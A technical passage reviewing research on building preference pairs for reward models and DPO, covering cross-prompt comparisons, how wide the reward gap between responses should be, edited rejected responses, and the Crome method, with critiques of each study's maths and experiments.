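Sun and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to avoid wide reward gaps. They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a Bradley-Terry network's estimates of reward gaps converge on the true ones as the number of labels grows. The error bound involves dividing by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is roughly the probability that the first response wins. When one response almost always wins, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and the bound becomes very loose. They conclude that annotators should compare responses that are relatively close in reward, which is in tension with their case for cross-prompt comparison.

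Labels become less informative as they become more accurate. If a response wins 99% of the time, the label is almost always correct, but we learn little about how much better that response is, since one that wins 99.9% of the time would produce nearly the same labels.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, address this tension by choosing which pairs to send to annotators. They use Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a model's weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, the information from a set of comparisons is

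$$I = \sum_i (\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})^\top\, p_i(1-p_i).$$

The most informative pairs therefore have very different features but an uncertain winner. At a reward gap of 1, $p(1-p)$ is 0.197, and at a gap of 3 it is 0.045, so a pair with a gap of 3 would need features about twice as far apart to provide as much information. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with an obvious winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

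The variety and number of available pairs are a better argument for cross-prompt comparison than label accuracy is. A poem and a set of kettle instructions can be equally good while differing in almost every feature, whereas two poems written for the same prompt often differ in only a few. With two responses to each of 10,000 prompts, there are 10,000 same-prompt pairs and almost 200 million cross-prompt pairs.

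Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two datasets, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules based on Fisher information gave the best and most stable results. Letting the rules choose cross-prompt pairs made much better use of a fixed number of labels. This is evidence for carefully chosen cross-prompt pairs, but a random pair may well have an obvious winner.

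### Can people make these judgements?

The simulated annotators had the same skill in both designs, but people may find it harder to compare a poem with kettle instructions than to compare two poems. In the Gaussian example with equal variances, a 29% drop in $\beta$ would cancel the improvement in accuracy.

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked people to compare responses to the same prompt and responses to different prompts, using summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test made 2,000 comparisons, with two workers for each, and could call a pair equal. The table shows how often people agreed with each other.

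| Dataset | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 70.1% | 68.8% |

Agreement was lower on both datasets when the answers came from different prompts, though the difference on the helpfulness data is small enough to be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues describe the cross-prompt average as 68%, but the figures in their table average 65.4%. Agreement between people and GPT-3.5 Turbo also fell, from 63% to 60% on summaries and from 72% to 71% on the helpfulness data.

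Sun and colleagues' model predicts that agreement should rise when the prompts differ. In the Gaussian example, two independent annotators would agree about 59% of the time within prompts and 64% across them. The observed fall in agreement suggests that people were worse at comparing answers across prompts, that the prompts differed little in average answer quality, or both. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, and this is one small set of judgements, but it doesn't support the claim that human labels become more reliable when the prompts differ.

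People were able to compare responses to different prompts. When both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, annotators chose between them 71% of the time and called the rest equal. In one pair where both had lost, one response suggested that a scratching dog might have dry skin and need a bath, and the other refused to help with a chili recipe. People preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question. Same-prompt labels record both responses as rejected, so the cross-prompt label adds information.

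Other comparisons paired a response that had won under its own prompt with one that had lost under a different prompt. In 48% of these, annotators did not prefer the earlier winner. They chose the earlier loser in 19% and called the pair equal in 28% (figures rounded). Some of these labels must be mistakes, but others are probably right, because the loser of a pair of good responses can easily be better than the winner of a pair of bad ones.

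Comparing summaries across prompts also takes more work per label, because an annotator has to read two Reddit posts instead of one. On the other hand, it needs only one response per prompt. Bansal and colleagues point out that this could help with languages for which responses are scarce.

Some pairs of prompts hardly make sense to compare. Bansal and colleagues mention a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi. An annotator who prefers the recipe to a refusal may just be judging the requests. Bansal and colleagues suggest comparing only similar prompts, which would avoid such cases but also reduce the variety that makes cross-prompt pairs useful.

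### Guessing the labels

*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses cross-prompt comparisons without annotating them. Its method, RPO, extends DPO by assuming that a response preferred under one prompt is also better than a response rejected under another. A batch of eight ordinary preference pairs then provides 64 comparisons, 56 of them cross-prompt. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) applies the same idea to image generators.

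RPO's loss scores each response under its own prompt, so the method makes cross-prompt comparisons with guessed labels. The example Yin and colleagues use to explain it would instead involve a mismatched negative, because it counts a poor answer to a question about sunlight and plants as a poor answer to a question about photosynthesis too.

The loss multiplies each gap between implicit rewards by a weight:

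$$L = -\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\omega_{ij}\,[\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r(x_j,y_{l,j})]\big).$$

Here $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward, and $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of preferred and rejected responses in the batch. The weight $\omega_{ij}$ is larger when the two prompts are more similar in meaning, and the weights for each preferred response add up to 1.

Similarity also matters because DPO leaves the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ out of its reward, where $\beta$ is DPO's penalty strength. This term cancels when the two answers share a prompt, but not when their prompts differ. Yin and colleagues assume it is about the same for similar prompts and rely on small weights to limit the error for less similar ones. They acknowledge this as a limitation.

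They trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data to test several ways of setting the weights. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the test set.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, same-prompt pairs only | 72.3% |
| RPO, equal weights | 68.4% |
| RPO, 80% of the weight on the same-prompt pair | 69.9% |
| RPO, weights based on prompt similarity | 78.5% |
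| RPO, similarity weights, preferred and rejected responses shuffled separately | 75.0% |

RPO did worse than DPO with equal weights but better with weights based on similarity. Bansal and colleagues' finding may explain why. If annotators don't prefer the earlier winner in 48% of cross-prompt comparisons, RPO's assumption will often be wrong for unrelated prompts. It is probably more reliable for similar prompts.

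The differences between the methods are less certain than they look. Every win rate is a multiple of 1/512, which suggests 512 test prompts and a standard error of about 2 points. The weights also change the scale of the gaps, which could explain some of the difference between the methods. Because the weights are inside the logistic function, equal weights in a batch of eight shrink every gap to an eighth of its size, much as reducing $\beta$ would.

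RPO with similarity weights also beat DPO on Llama-2 13B (72.7% against 63.3%) and Llama-2 7B (68.8% against 63.7%). On summaries, it raised Mistral-7B's score only from 48.8% to 50.0%.

### Collecting the labels

Bansal and colleagues trained language models on actual cross-prompt judgements, though most of these came from GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than people. They asked it which response better answered its own instruction, and treated a pair as tied if the answer changed when they swapped the order. Their method, joint preference optimisation (JPO), gives each prompt-response pair the score

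$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The left-hand term is DPO's implicit reward. The other term depends only on the prompt, so it can act as a learned prompt offset. It cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, and JPO then becomes ordinary DPO.

Mistral-7B trained with JPO beat the DPO version by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 points on dialogue, measured by win rate against the datasets' reference responses. But JPO had twice as many labels, because it used all of DPO's same-prompt pairs plus an equal number of cross-prompt pairs.

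A fairer test on summaries kept the total number of labels fixed. With half the labels from same-prompt comparisons and half from cross-prompt comparisons, JPO won 71.9% of the time, 4.2 points more than DPO. With cross-prompt labels alone, it won 71.7%. Increasing the cross-prompt labels from 4,000 to 9,000 changed the win rate by less than a point, so small differences in dataset size are unlikely to explain the advantage.

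Of the experiments here, this is the closest to a direct comparison of same-prompt and cross-prompt labels without a gold reward model. It suggests that cross-prompt labels can replace same-prompt ones, at least for summarisation. Summarisation is a favourable case because every prompt asks for the same kind of work, so an annotator can apply one standard to all the responses. Bansal and colleagues don't report a test with equal numbers of labels for dialogue, where prompts vary much more. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged the final answers, so the results may partly measure how well each method taught the model the judge's preferences.

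## How much worse should the rejected response be?

If two responses to the same prompt are almost equally good, annotators will often choose the wrong one. If the rejected response is terrible, the label is almost certainly right, but the reward model soon ranks the pair correctly and learns little more from it. A terrible response also gives the model more shortcuts. If the goldfish poem is paired with an unfinished sentence, the model can pick the poem by its length, grammar or rhymes without checking the rule about the letter g.

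### What makes a pair hard?

Researchers may call a pair "hard" because the responses are close in quality, similar in wording, or close in score under the current reward model. The table shows how a pair can be hard in one of these senses but not in another. In its examples, the preferred response is always the poem that follows the letter rule, and the reward model has learned to give higher scores for polish but not for following the rule.

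| Rejected response | Difference in quality | Difference in wording | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally polished poem that also follows the rule | Tiny | Large | Near zero |
| The same poem with "Golden" changed to "Bright" | Large, because it breaks the rule | One word | Near zero |
| A more polished poem that ignores the rule | Large | Large | Negative |
| An unfinished sentence | Very large | Large | Large |

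The reward model correctly gives the preferred poem and the equally good one similar rewards, because the label for that pair is close to a coin toss. It also gives the edited poem a similar reward even though that poem breaks a rule, an error that training on the label would correct. A developer who discards every pair with a small reward gap loses this useful pair along with the noisy one.

### Removing the close pairs

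Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for large gaps. Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. If many annotators judged every pair, the loss would be

$$L_{\text{expected}} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d)).$$

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so training uses $-\log\sigma(d)$, as if $p$ were 1. The two losses differ by $(1-p)\,d$, and the average squared difference is $\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^2d^2]$. Lin and colleagues write this as

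$$\text{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}\,p)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[d^2].$$

They conclude that one label per pair is a better substitute for many when $p$ is high on average and varies little. Collecting more labels would be expensive. They calculate that estimating $p$ to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence can take 97 labels for one pair.

The derivation splits the average into two factors, which is valid only if $p$ and $d$ are unrelated, but in the Bradley-Terry model $p$ equals $\sigma(d)$. Without the split, the squared difference between the losses is 0 at a gap of 0, 0.072 at a gap of 1, 0.057 at 2 and 0.001 at 5. The losses are therefore close when the gap is large, but they are also equal when the scores are tied, because the loss is then the same whichever response wins. The derivation also assumes that the better response is always labelled as preferred. If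 annotators make mistakes as often as the model predicts, the one-label loss equals the expected loss when averaged over many pairs, so single labels add noise but no bias.

The experiments are better evidence. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used the absolute gap between the two responses' rewards, which they call Preference Difference, to estimate how clear each preference was. To check this, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on over half and agreed with the dataset's labels 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, its verdict was the same every time on fewer than 40%, and it agreed with the labels less than half the time.

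They then kept only the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a new reward model on them, and used it for reinforcement learning. The table shows the resulting language models' win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4. The last row is for DPO with the same filter.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
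| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2 7B, with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

Both subset columns show the best result from several subset sizes, which gives them an advantage over the models trained on all pairs. Comparing filtered subsets with random ones is fairer, and the filtered subsets did better by 6 to 11 points. The best subsets contained 40 to 60% of the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that stricter filtering can hurt because the remaining preferences are too simple. Filtering by gap size made the gaps both larger on average and more consistent, so the results can't show whether consistency helps on its own.

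Surprisingly, the filtered reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as the others. Only their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they gave to the correct label, rose. A model can improve this figure just by being more confident. Suppose the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score is 1, 1 and −1 on three pairs. The model orders two of the three correctly, and its calibrated accuracy is 0.58. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but raises the figure to 0.63.

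More confident scores could also explain part of the gain in reinforcement learning, because larger reward gaps let the language model move further from its starting point. Researchers could test this by putting all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

Noisy labels can affect a reward model's confidence more than its accuracy. In an earlier experiment, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*) reversed 30% of the labels at random in four preference datasets. Across four base models, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. With 30% of labels reversed, even a unanimous preference looks like a 70–30 split, so the best reward gap is 0.85, but the order of the two responses stays the same. Unlike these random reversals, real mistakes are concentrated in the close pairs, where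 they leave little evidence of which response is better.

### When the rejected response is too bad

Developers often build DPO pairs from the samples that a reward model scores highest and lowest for each prompt. Drawing more samples tends to widen the gap between the two scores. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that drawing more samples can also make the trained model worse. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

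To find out which end of the range was responsible, they calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of each prompt's scores. They then picked the responses closest to the mean and to one and two SDs on either side of it, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. These seven points form 21 pairs, and they trained a separate model on each pair, starting from each of four models. The table shows a repeat of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt.

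| Rejected response | Win rate with the highest-scoring response preferred | Win rate with a response 2 SDs above the mean preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SDs below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SDs above the mean | 28.4% | |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a rejected response two SDs below the mean, but the evidence for that exact point is weak. When the highest-scoring response is preferred, rejected responses anywhere from the mean to two SDs below it give nearly the same result, and with 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2, differences of a point or so could easily be due to chance. The losses at the two ends are much clearer. The model learned little when the rejected response was almost as good as the preferred one, and it scored about 7 points lower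 with the very worst response than with the recommended one.

They argue that using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one hurts performance because the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples, until the loss saturates and the model overfits to outliers. The pairs of highest and lowest did have the lowest training loss, as one would expect if they were easy to tell apart. But the mathematical argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains the language model's implicit rewards instead. The size of the gap also seems an incomplete explanation, since moving the rejected response from the mean to two SDs below it did no harm. Perhaps the worst of 400 responses often fails in an unusual way, such as by repeating itself, or is a good response that the reward model has misjudged.

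For developers with fewer samples, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the worst of five random responses as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the preferred one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two SDs below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is about 1.2 SDs below the mean on average, which is still within the range that worked well. With this rule, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200 improved all four models, though one got slightly worse between 100 and 200.

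### Does the preferred response matter more?

Under that rule, the extra samples improve only the preferred response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the quality of the preferred or the rejected response matters more. They gave each prompt five responses and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one set of experiments they always preferred the best response and varied the rejected one, and in the other they always rejected the worst and varied the preferred one. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs.

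| Preferred | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the preferred response moved the win rate by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 3. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the same preferred responses and only widened the gap between them and the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

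These results fit with those of Xiao and colleagues if a pair needs some minimum gap, beyond which a worse rejected response adds little. Using the worst response also did no harm in Pan and colleagues' study, but the worst of five responses is probably less extreme than the worst of 400.

The bottom row of the table also suggests that a language model can learn from two weak responses, since the starting model's win rate was only 12.7%. These responses were weak compared with the other responses to the same prompt, which were written by different language models. Even the low-ranked ones may have been better than what the starting model would have written. On the smaller Open Assistant dataset, pairs of low and worst responses raised the win rate only to 15.2%, and accuracy on a test of following precise instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.5%.

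Pan and colleagues' theory explains why the rejected response might matter less. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the language model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then their distribution $\pi_l$ cancels with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the trained model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, $\pi_w$. Replacing one kind of terrible response with another changes $\pi_l only where $\pi_w$ is close to zero, so it should make little difference.

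In practice $\beta$ is usually much smaller than 1. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so halving how often a good response appears among the rejected ones multiplies its weight by 1,024. Which good responses appear among the rejected ones could therefore matter a great deal at the optimum. Training normally stops well short of it, which may be why the experiments show a smaller effect.

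### Quality gaps and irrelevant differences

Two pairs with the same quality gap can differ greatly in wording. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose choosing pairs where the gap is large compared with the other differences. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap under an existing reward model, and $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log probabilities that the starting language model gives the two responses.

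If one pair has a reward gap of 0.030 and a total distance of 450, and another has a gap of 0.025 and a distance of 300, the usual method picks the first because its gap is larger. DCRM picks the second because its score is about 25% higher. These values are realistic, since the average gaps in Huang and Goyal's datasets were between 0.01 and 0.04. When gaps are this small, DCRM's numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the gap, so the score is nearly proportional to the gap divided by the distance. Edit distance makes up most of the denominator.

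Their method, which they call best-of-$N^2$ pairing, considers every possible pair of the $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the pair with the highest DCRM, so it needs no new responses. They tested it with DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, usually with five responses per prompt. Each arrow in the table goes from the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate with the original pairs to the win rate with pairs chosen by DCRM.

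| Source of the responses | Training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Training LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 22.4% → 22.4% | 22.8% → 24.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5% → 17.4% | 19.4% → 21.7% |
| One from Gemma-2-9B, one from Mistral-7B | 14.1% → 16.8% | 20.0% → 24.5% |

Most of the gains are about 2 points. The larger gains in the bottom row come from a comparison that Huang and Goyal acknowledge was unequal, because the original dataset had only one response from each model, while DCRM could choose from several.

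The quality gap between the two responses accounts for most of the improvement. When Huang and Goyal chose LLaMA-2 pairs by distance alone, the win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, not far above the untrained model's 12.6%. Leaving out only the edit distance raised the win rate from 22.4% to 24.0%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 16.1% to 14.6%. Across datasets, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement from training, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone.

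Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs. In pairs written by LLaMA-3.2, only 43% of these differences were both relevant to quality and in favour of the preferred response. Choosing pairs by DCRM raised this share to 45%, but for LLaMA-2 it stayed at about 42%. So even in the selected pairs, most of the prominent differences were irrelevant to quality or did not favour the preferred response.

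Shen, Sharma and Qin had earlier tested the opposite approach, choosing pairs of responses with dissimilar content. They trained reward models on pairs whose numerical representations had a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on the same number of random pairs. Dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. The comparison didn't account for quality gaps between responses, so a dissimilar pair could have had more useful differences, more irrelevant ones, or both.

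### From DPO to separate reward models

Some of these results may apply only to DPO. When Pan and colleagues kept the best responses as preferred and used the language model's own latest responses as rejected, DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone reached 35.8%, so most of the benefit came from imitating good answers.

A separate reward model doesn't write responses, so it can't benefit from good preferred responses in this way. For its loss, pairing an excellent response with a good one has no built-in advantage over pairing a mediocre response with a bad one. It probably matters more whether the training pairs cover the quality of the responses that developers will use the model to judge. For example, a reward model that has to choose among 64 good answers needs to be trained to tell good answers apart.

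The two kinds of model also generalise differently, even with the same data, loss and starting network. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each computes its score. In an explicit reward model, let $h$ be the network's final representation of the prompt and response. If training changes only the linear layer on top of it, one step on a preference pair changes the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

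$$\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle.$$

Training a reward model on a comparison raises its score for a new response if that response's representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's, even if the new and preferred responses share no words. DPO's implicit reward depends on the probability of each token, so training on one good answer can lower the score of another that says the same thing in different words.

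Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models on them. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On reworded responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

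The same pattern appeared in real preference data, but it was less extreme. With six language models trained on UltraFeedback, explicit reward models usually did better on held-out pairs and on paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, which the training data didn't focus on, implicit models did about as well or better. So explicit models are better mainly at handling changes of wording.

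Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to generate correct answers as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit and an explicit model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate on new networks, slightly better than the explicit one, but it produced no correct routes.

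Huang and Goyal's finding that similar wording helps may therefore apply less strongly to explicit reward models. When two responses differ in hundreds of incidental words, DPO changes the probabilities of all those words, whereas they affect an explicit model only as far as they change its representation of the whole response. Very similar wording could even be a disadvantage, because Xie and colleagues would expect a small update from a pair of programs that differ by one serious bug, although DCRM would give that pair a high score.

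## Should the rejected response be an edited copy of the preferred one?

Huang and Goyal's measure favours pairs with a large quality gap and similar wording. A developer can make the wording nearly identical by copying the preferred response and changing one thing, such as "Golden" to "Bright" in the goldfish poem. With the three features from earlier (mentions a goldfish, starts every sentence with g, rhymes cleanly), the preferred poem is (1, 1, 1), the edited one is (1, 0, 1) and the difference is (0, 1, 0). The label can therefore change only the weight on the letter rule. The developer doesn't need an annotator to label the pair, because whoever made the edit knows which version has the fault.

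Few edits change only what they are meant to change. Removing two facts from an answer also shortens it, and a language model that rewrites the answer may change its tone as well. The reward model learns from these differences in length and tone too.

### What differs between the two sides

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, made this point exact for reward models that score image captions. Their preferred response is a human-written caption, and the rejected one is usually the same caption with a detail changed, so that a red fence becomes a blue one. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that caption $y$ appears as the preferred response for image $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. They prove that the loss is lowest when the score is

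$$s^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + C,$$

where $\beta$ is a factor by which their loss multiplies every reward gap and $C$ is a constant.

A response scores highly if it is more typical of the preferred side than of the rejected side, regardless of why. Suppose that 30% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones contain a table, and that tables are unrelated to everything else. With $\beta = 1$, having a table adds log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to the score, and not having one adds log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. A response with a table therefore scores 1.35 higher than an otherwise identical one without, even if annotators never cared about tables. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward learns every difference between the two sides, including author, length and style.

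The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any score, and independent draws for the two sides of a comparison. It also assumes that every response has some chance of appearing on either side. Training on edited captions only partly fits these assumptions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In each batch of eight pairs, they compare every preferred caption with all eight rejected ones, scoring each caption with its own image. For each preferred caption, seven of these comparisons are cross-prompt and have assumed labels, which is why the formula has one constant for all images rather than a separate offset for each. The eighth compares the caption with its own edit, so the draws aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply.

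Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on edited negatives consists entirely of comparisons between a response and its own edit. A companion result covers these too, for a linear layer on a frozen network. If $\Delta h$ is the preferred response's representation minus the rejected one's, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a fixed penalty on large weights, the best weights in the simplest case satisfy

$$w = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^\top \Delta h)\,\Delta h\big].$$

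The weights are an average of the differences between the two responses in each pair, and the pairs that the model gets wrong or is least sure of count most. Random differences tend to cancel across pairs, which leaves the differences that usually point the same way. Li and colleagues used an optimiser that doesn't minimise exactly this objective, so they also tested the claim by experiment.

A reward model trained with human captions as preferred and a language model's captions of the same images as rejected scored 36.0%, below chance, on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs about images. It also picked captions with more invented objects than random selection did. The model had apparently learned to recognise human authors, which doesn't help when language models wrote both responses. Training with the language model's captions as preferred and edited copies of them as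 rejected gave a score of 68.9%.

Their theory also shows what edits can add to mismatched negatives. In a simplified example, each caption is a correct or incorrect version of some topic, and 80% of the preferred captions on each topic are correct. Captions borrowed from other images are correct just as often, so correctness cancels out and the best score depends only on the topic. If an edit instead swaps correct and incorrect versions, the best score is higher for the correct version by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, even though one label in five is wrong.

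A model trained only on captions from other images got 99% of its training task right but scored 55.9% on the benchmark, slightly below the untrained network. Training on edited captions worked better. With a frozen network, it also beat training on the same number of curated pairs, by 57.4% to 54.4% on the benchmark's main categories. But fine-tuning the whole network raised the score for curated pairs to 61.3%, so the advantage of edited captions may not extend to reward models trained in the usual way. Changing every editable detail in each caption, about 14 per caption, instead of just one raised the overall score only from 67.3% to 68.1%.

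### Equal length doesn't teach a model to ignore length

If both responses in every pair are equally long, training can't teach the reward model to favour or penalise length. The difference in length is always zero, so the pairs don't determine the weight on length, much as same-prompt pairs don't determine the prompt offset.

About two thirds of the edited captions had exactly as many words as the originals, and most of the rest were shorter. Yet in repeated runs, the correlation between caption score and length was −0.57 for models built on a 2-billion-parameter network and +0.44 for models built on an 8-billion-parameter one. In a benchmark category where length reveals the answer, the main 2B model scored 99.8% and the 8B model scored 18.7%.

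A developer who wants a reward model to ignore length therefore needs pairs in which length varies but doesn't predict the winner. Tie pairs are one way to provide them.

### Editing one attribute at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues present Crome, a method that combines edits with tie pairs. They start with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer. For example, if the prompt asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming, it lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

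Gemini then rewrites the preferred response to be worse on one attribute, and the rejected response to be better on one, with instructions to change as little else as possible. The preferred response is labelled better than its degraded copy, and the upgraded copy better than the original rejected response. Repeating this for each attribute gives about ten new pairs for every original pair.

Li and colleagues' result implies an advantage to editing in both directions. If Gemini only made responses worse, signs of its style would appear only in rejected responses, and the reward model could learn to penalise that style. In Crome, Gemini's text is rejected in the degraded pairs and preferred in the upgraded ones, so its style does little to predict which response is preferred, at least before filtering.

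The tie pairs deal with features that change along with the edited attribute. A more complete answer is usually longer, even when the editing instruction says to change little else. Crome therefore takes two answers to one prompt, puts them under an unrelated prompt, and labels them equal. Completeness doesn't matter under the unrelated prompt, so any remaining preference for the longer answer adds to the loss. But, like RRM's ties, these pairs don't stop a model from rewarding length among relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues say the model learns to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, which still allows it to favor them in relevant answers.

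Finally, Crome applies RRM's filter to remove easy pairs, which leaves about 2.5 of the roughly 11 new pairs per original. The table shows RewardBench accuracy after Bradley-Terry training.

| Base network | Training | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | Ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 9B | RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 9B | Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |
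| Qwen 7B | Ordinary | 72.7% | 46.3% | 68.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 7B | RRM | 78.2% | 59.7% | 72.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 7B | Crome | 80.8% | 58.7% | 78.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 2B | Ordinary | 65.5% | 38.3% | 50.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2B | RRM | 67.0% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2B | Crome | 72.5% | 53.6% | 60.0% | 83.5% |

Crome's average is 2 to 5.5 points above RRM's, mostly because of higher scores on Safety and Reasoning. On Chat Hard, where many items resemble mismatched negatives, RRM scored higher with two of the three networks.

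On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the 9B Crome model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (74.0% against 74.6%), so its advantage appears only on data unlike the training set. One example is reWordBench, which changes RewardBench items in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos or quotation marks. Crome scored 69.8% on it, RRM 65.7% and the ordinary model 61.5%.

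For best-of-N, Srivastava and colleagues used versions of the three models that read two responses together. With 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's on 45% of prompts and RRM's on 22%, and rated the rest equal. On harmful prompts, Crome's choice was harmful 39.4% of the time and RRM's 41.7%. With only two responses to choose from, Crome's rate was 32.2%. All three reward models selected harmful responses more often when they had more responses to choose from, but the increase was smaller with Crome.

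A version of Crome with edits alone did worse on both RewardBench and reWordBench than every version with ties. Srivastava and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that edits can reveal which attributes matter even among many irrelevant ones. The proof assumes that an edit leaves the irrelevant attributes unchanged. Crome includes ties because real edits change them too.

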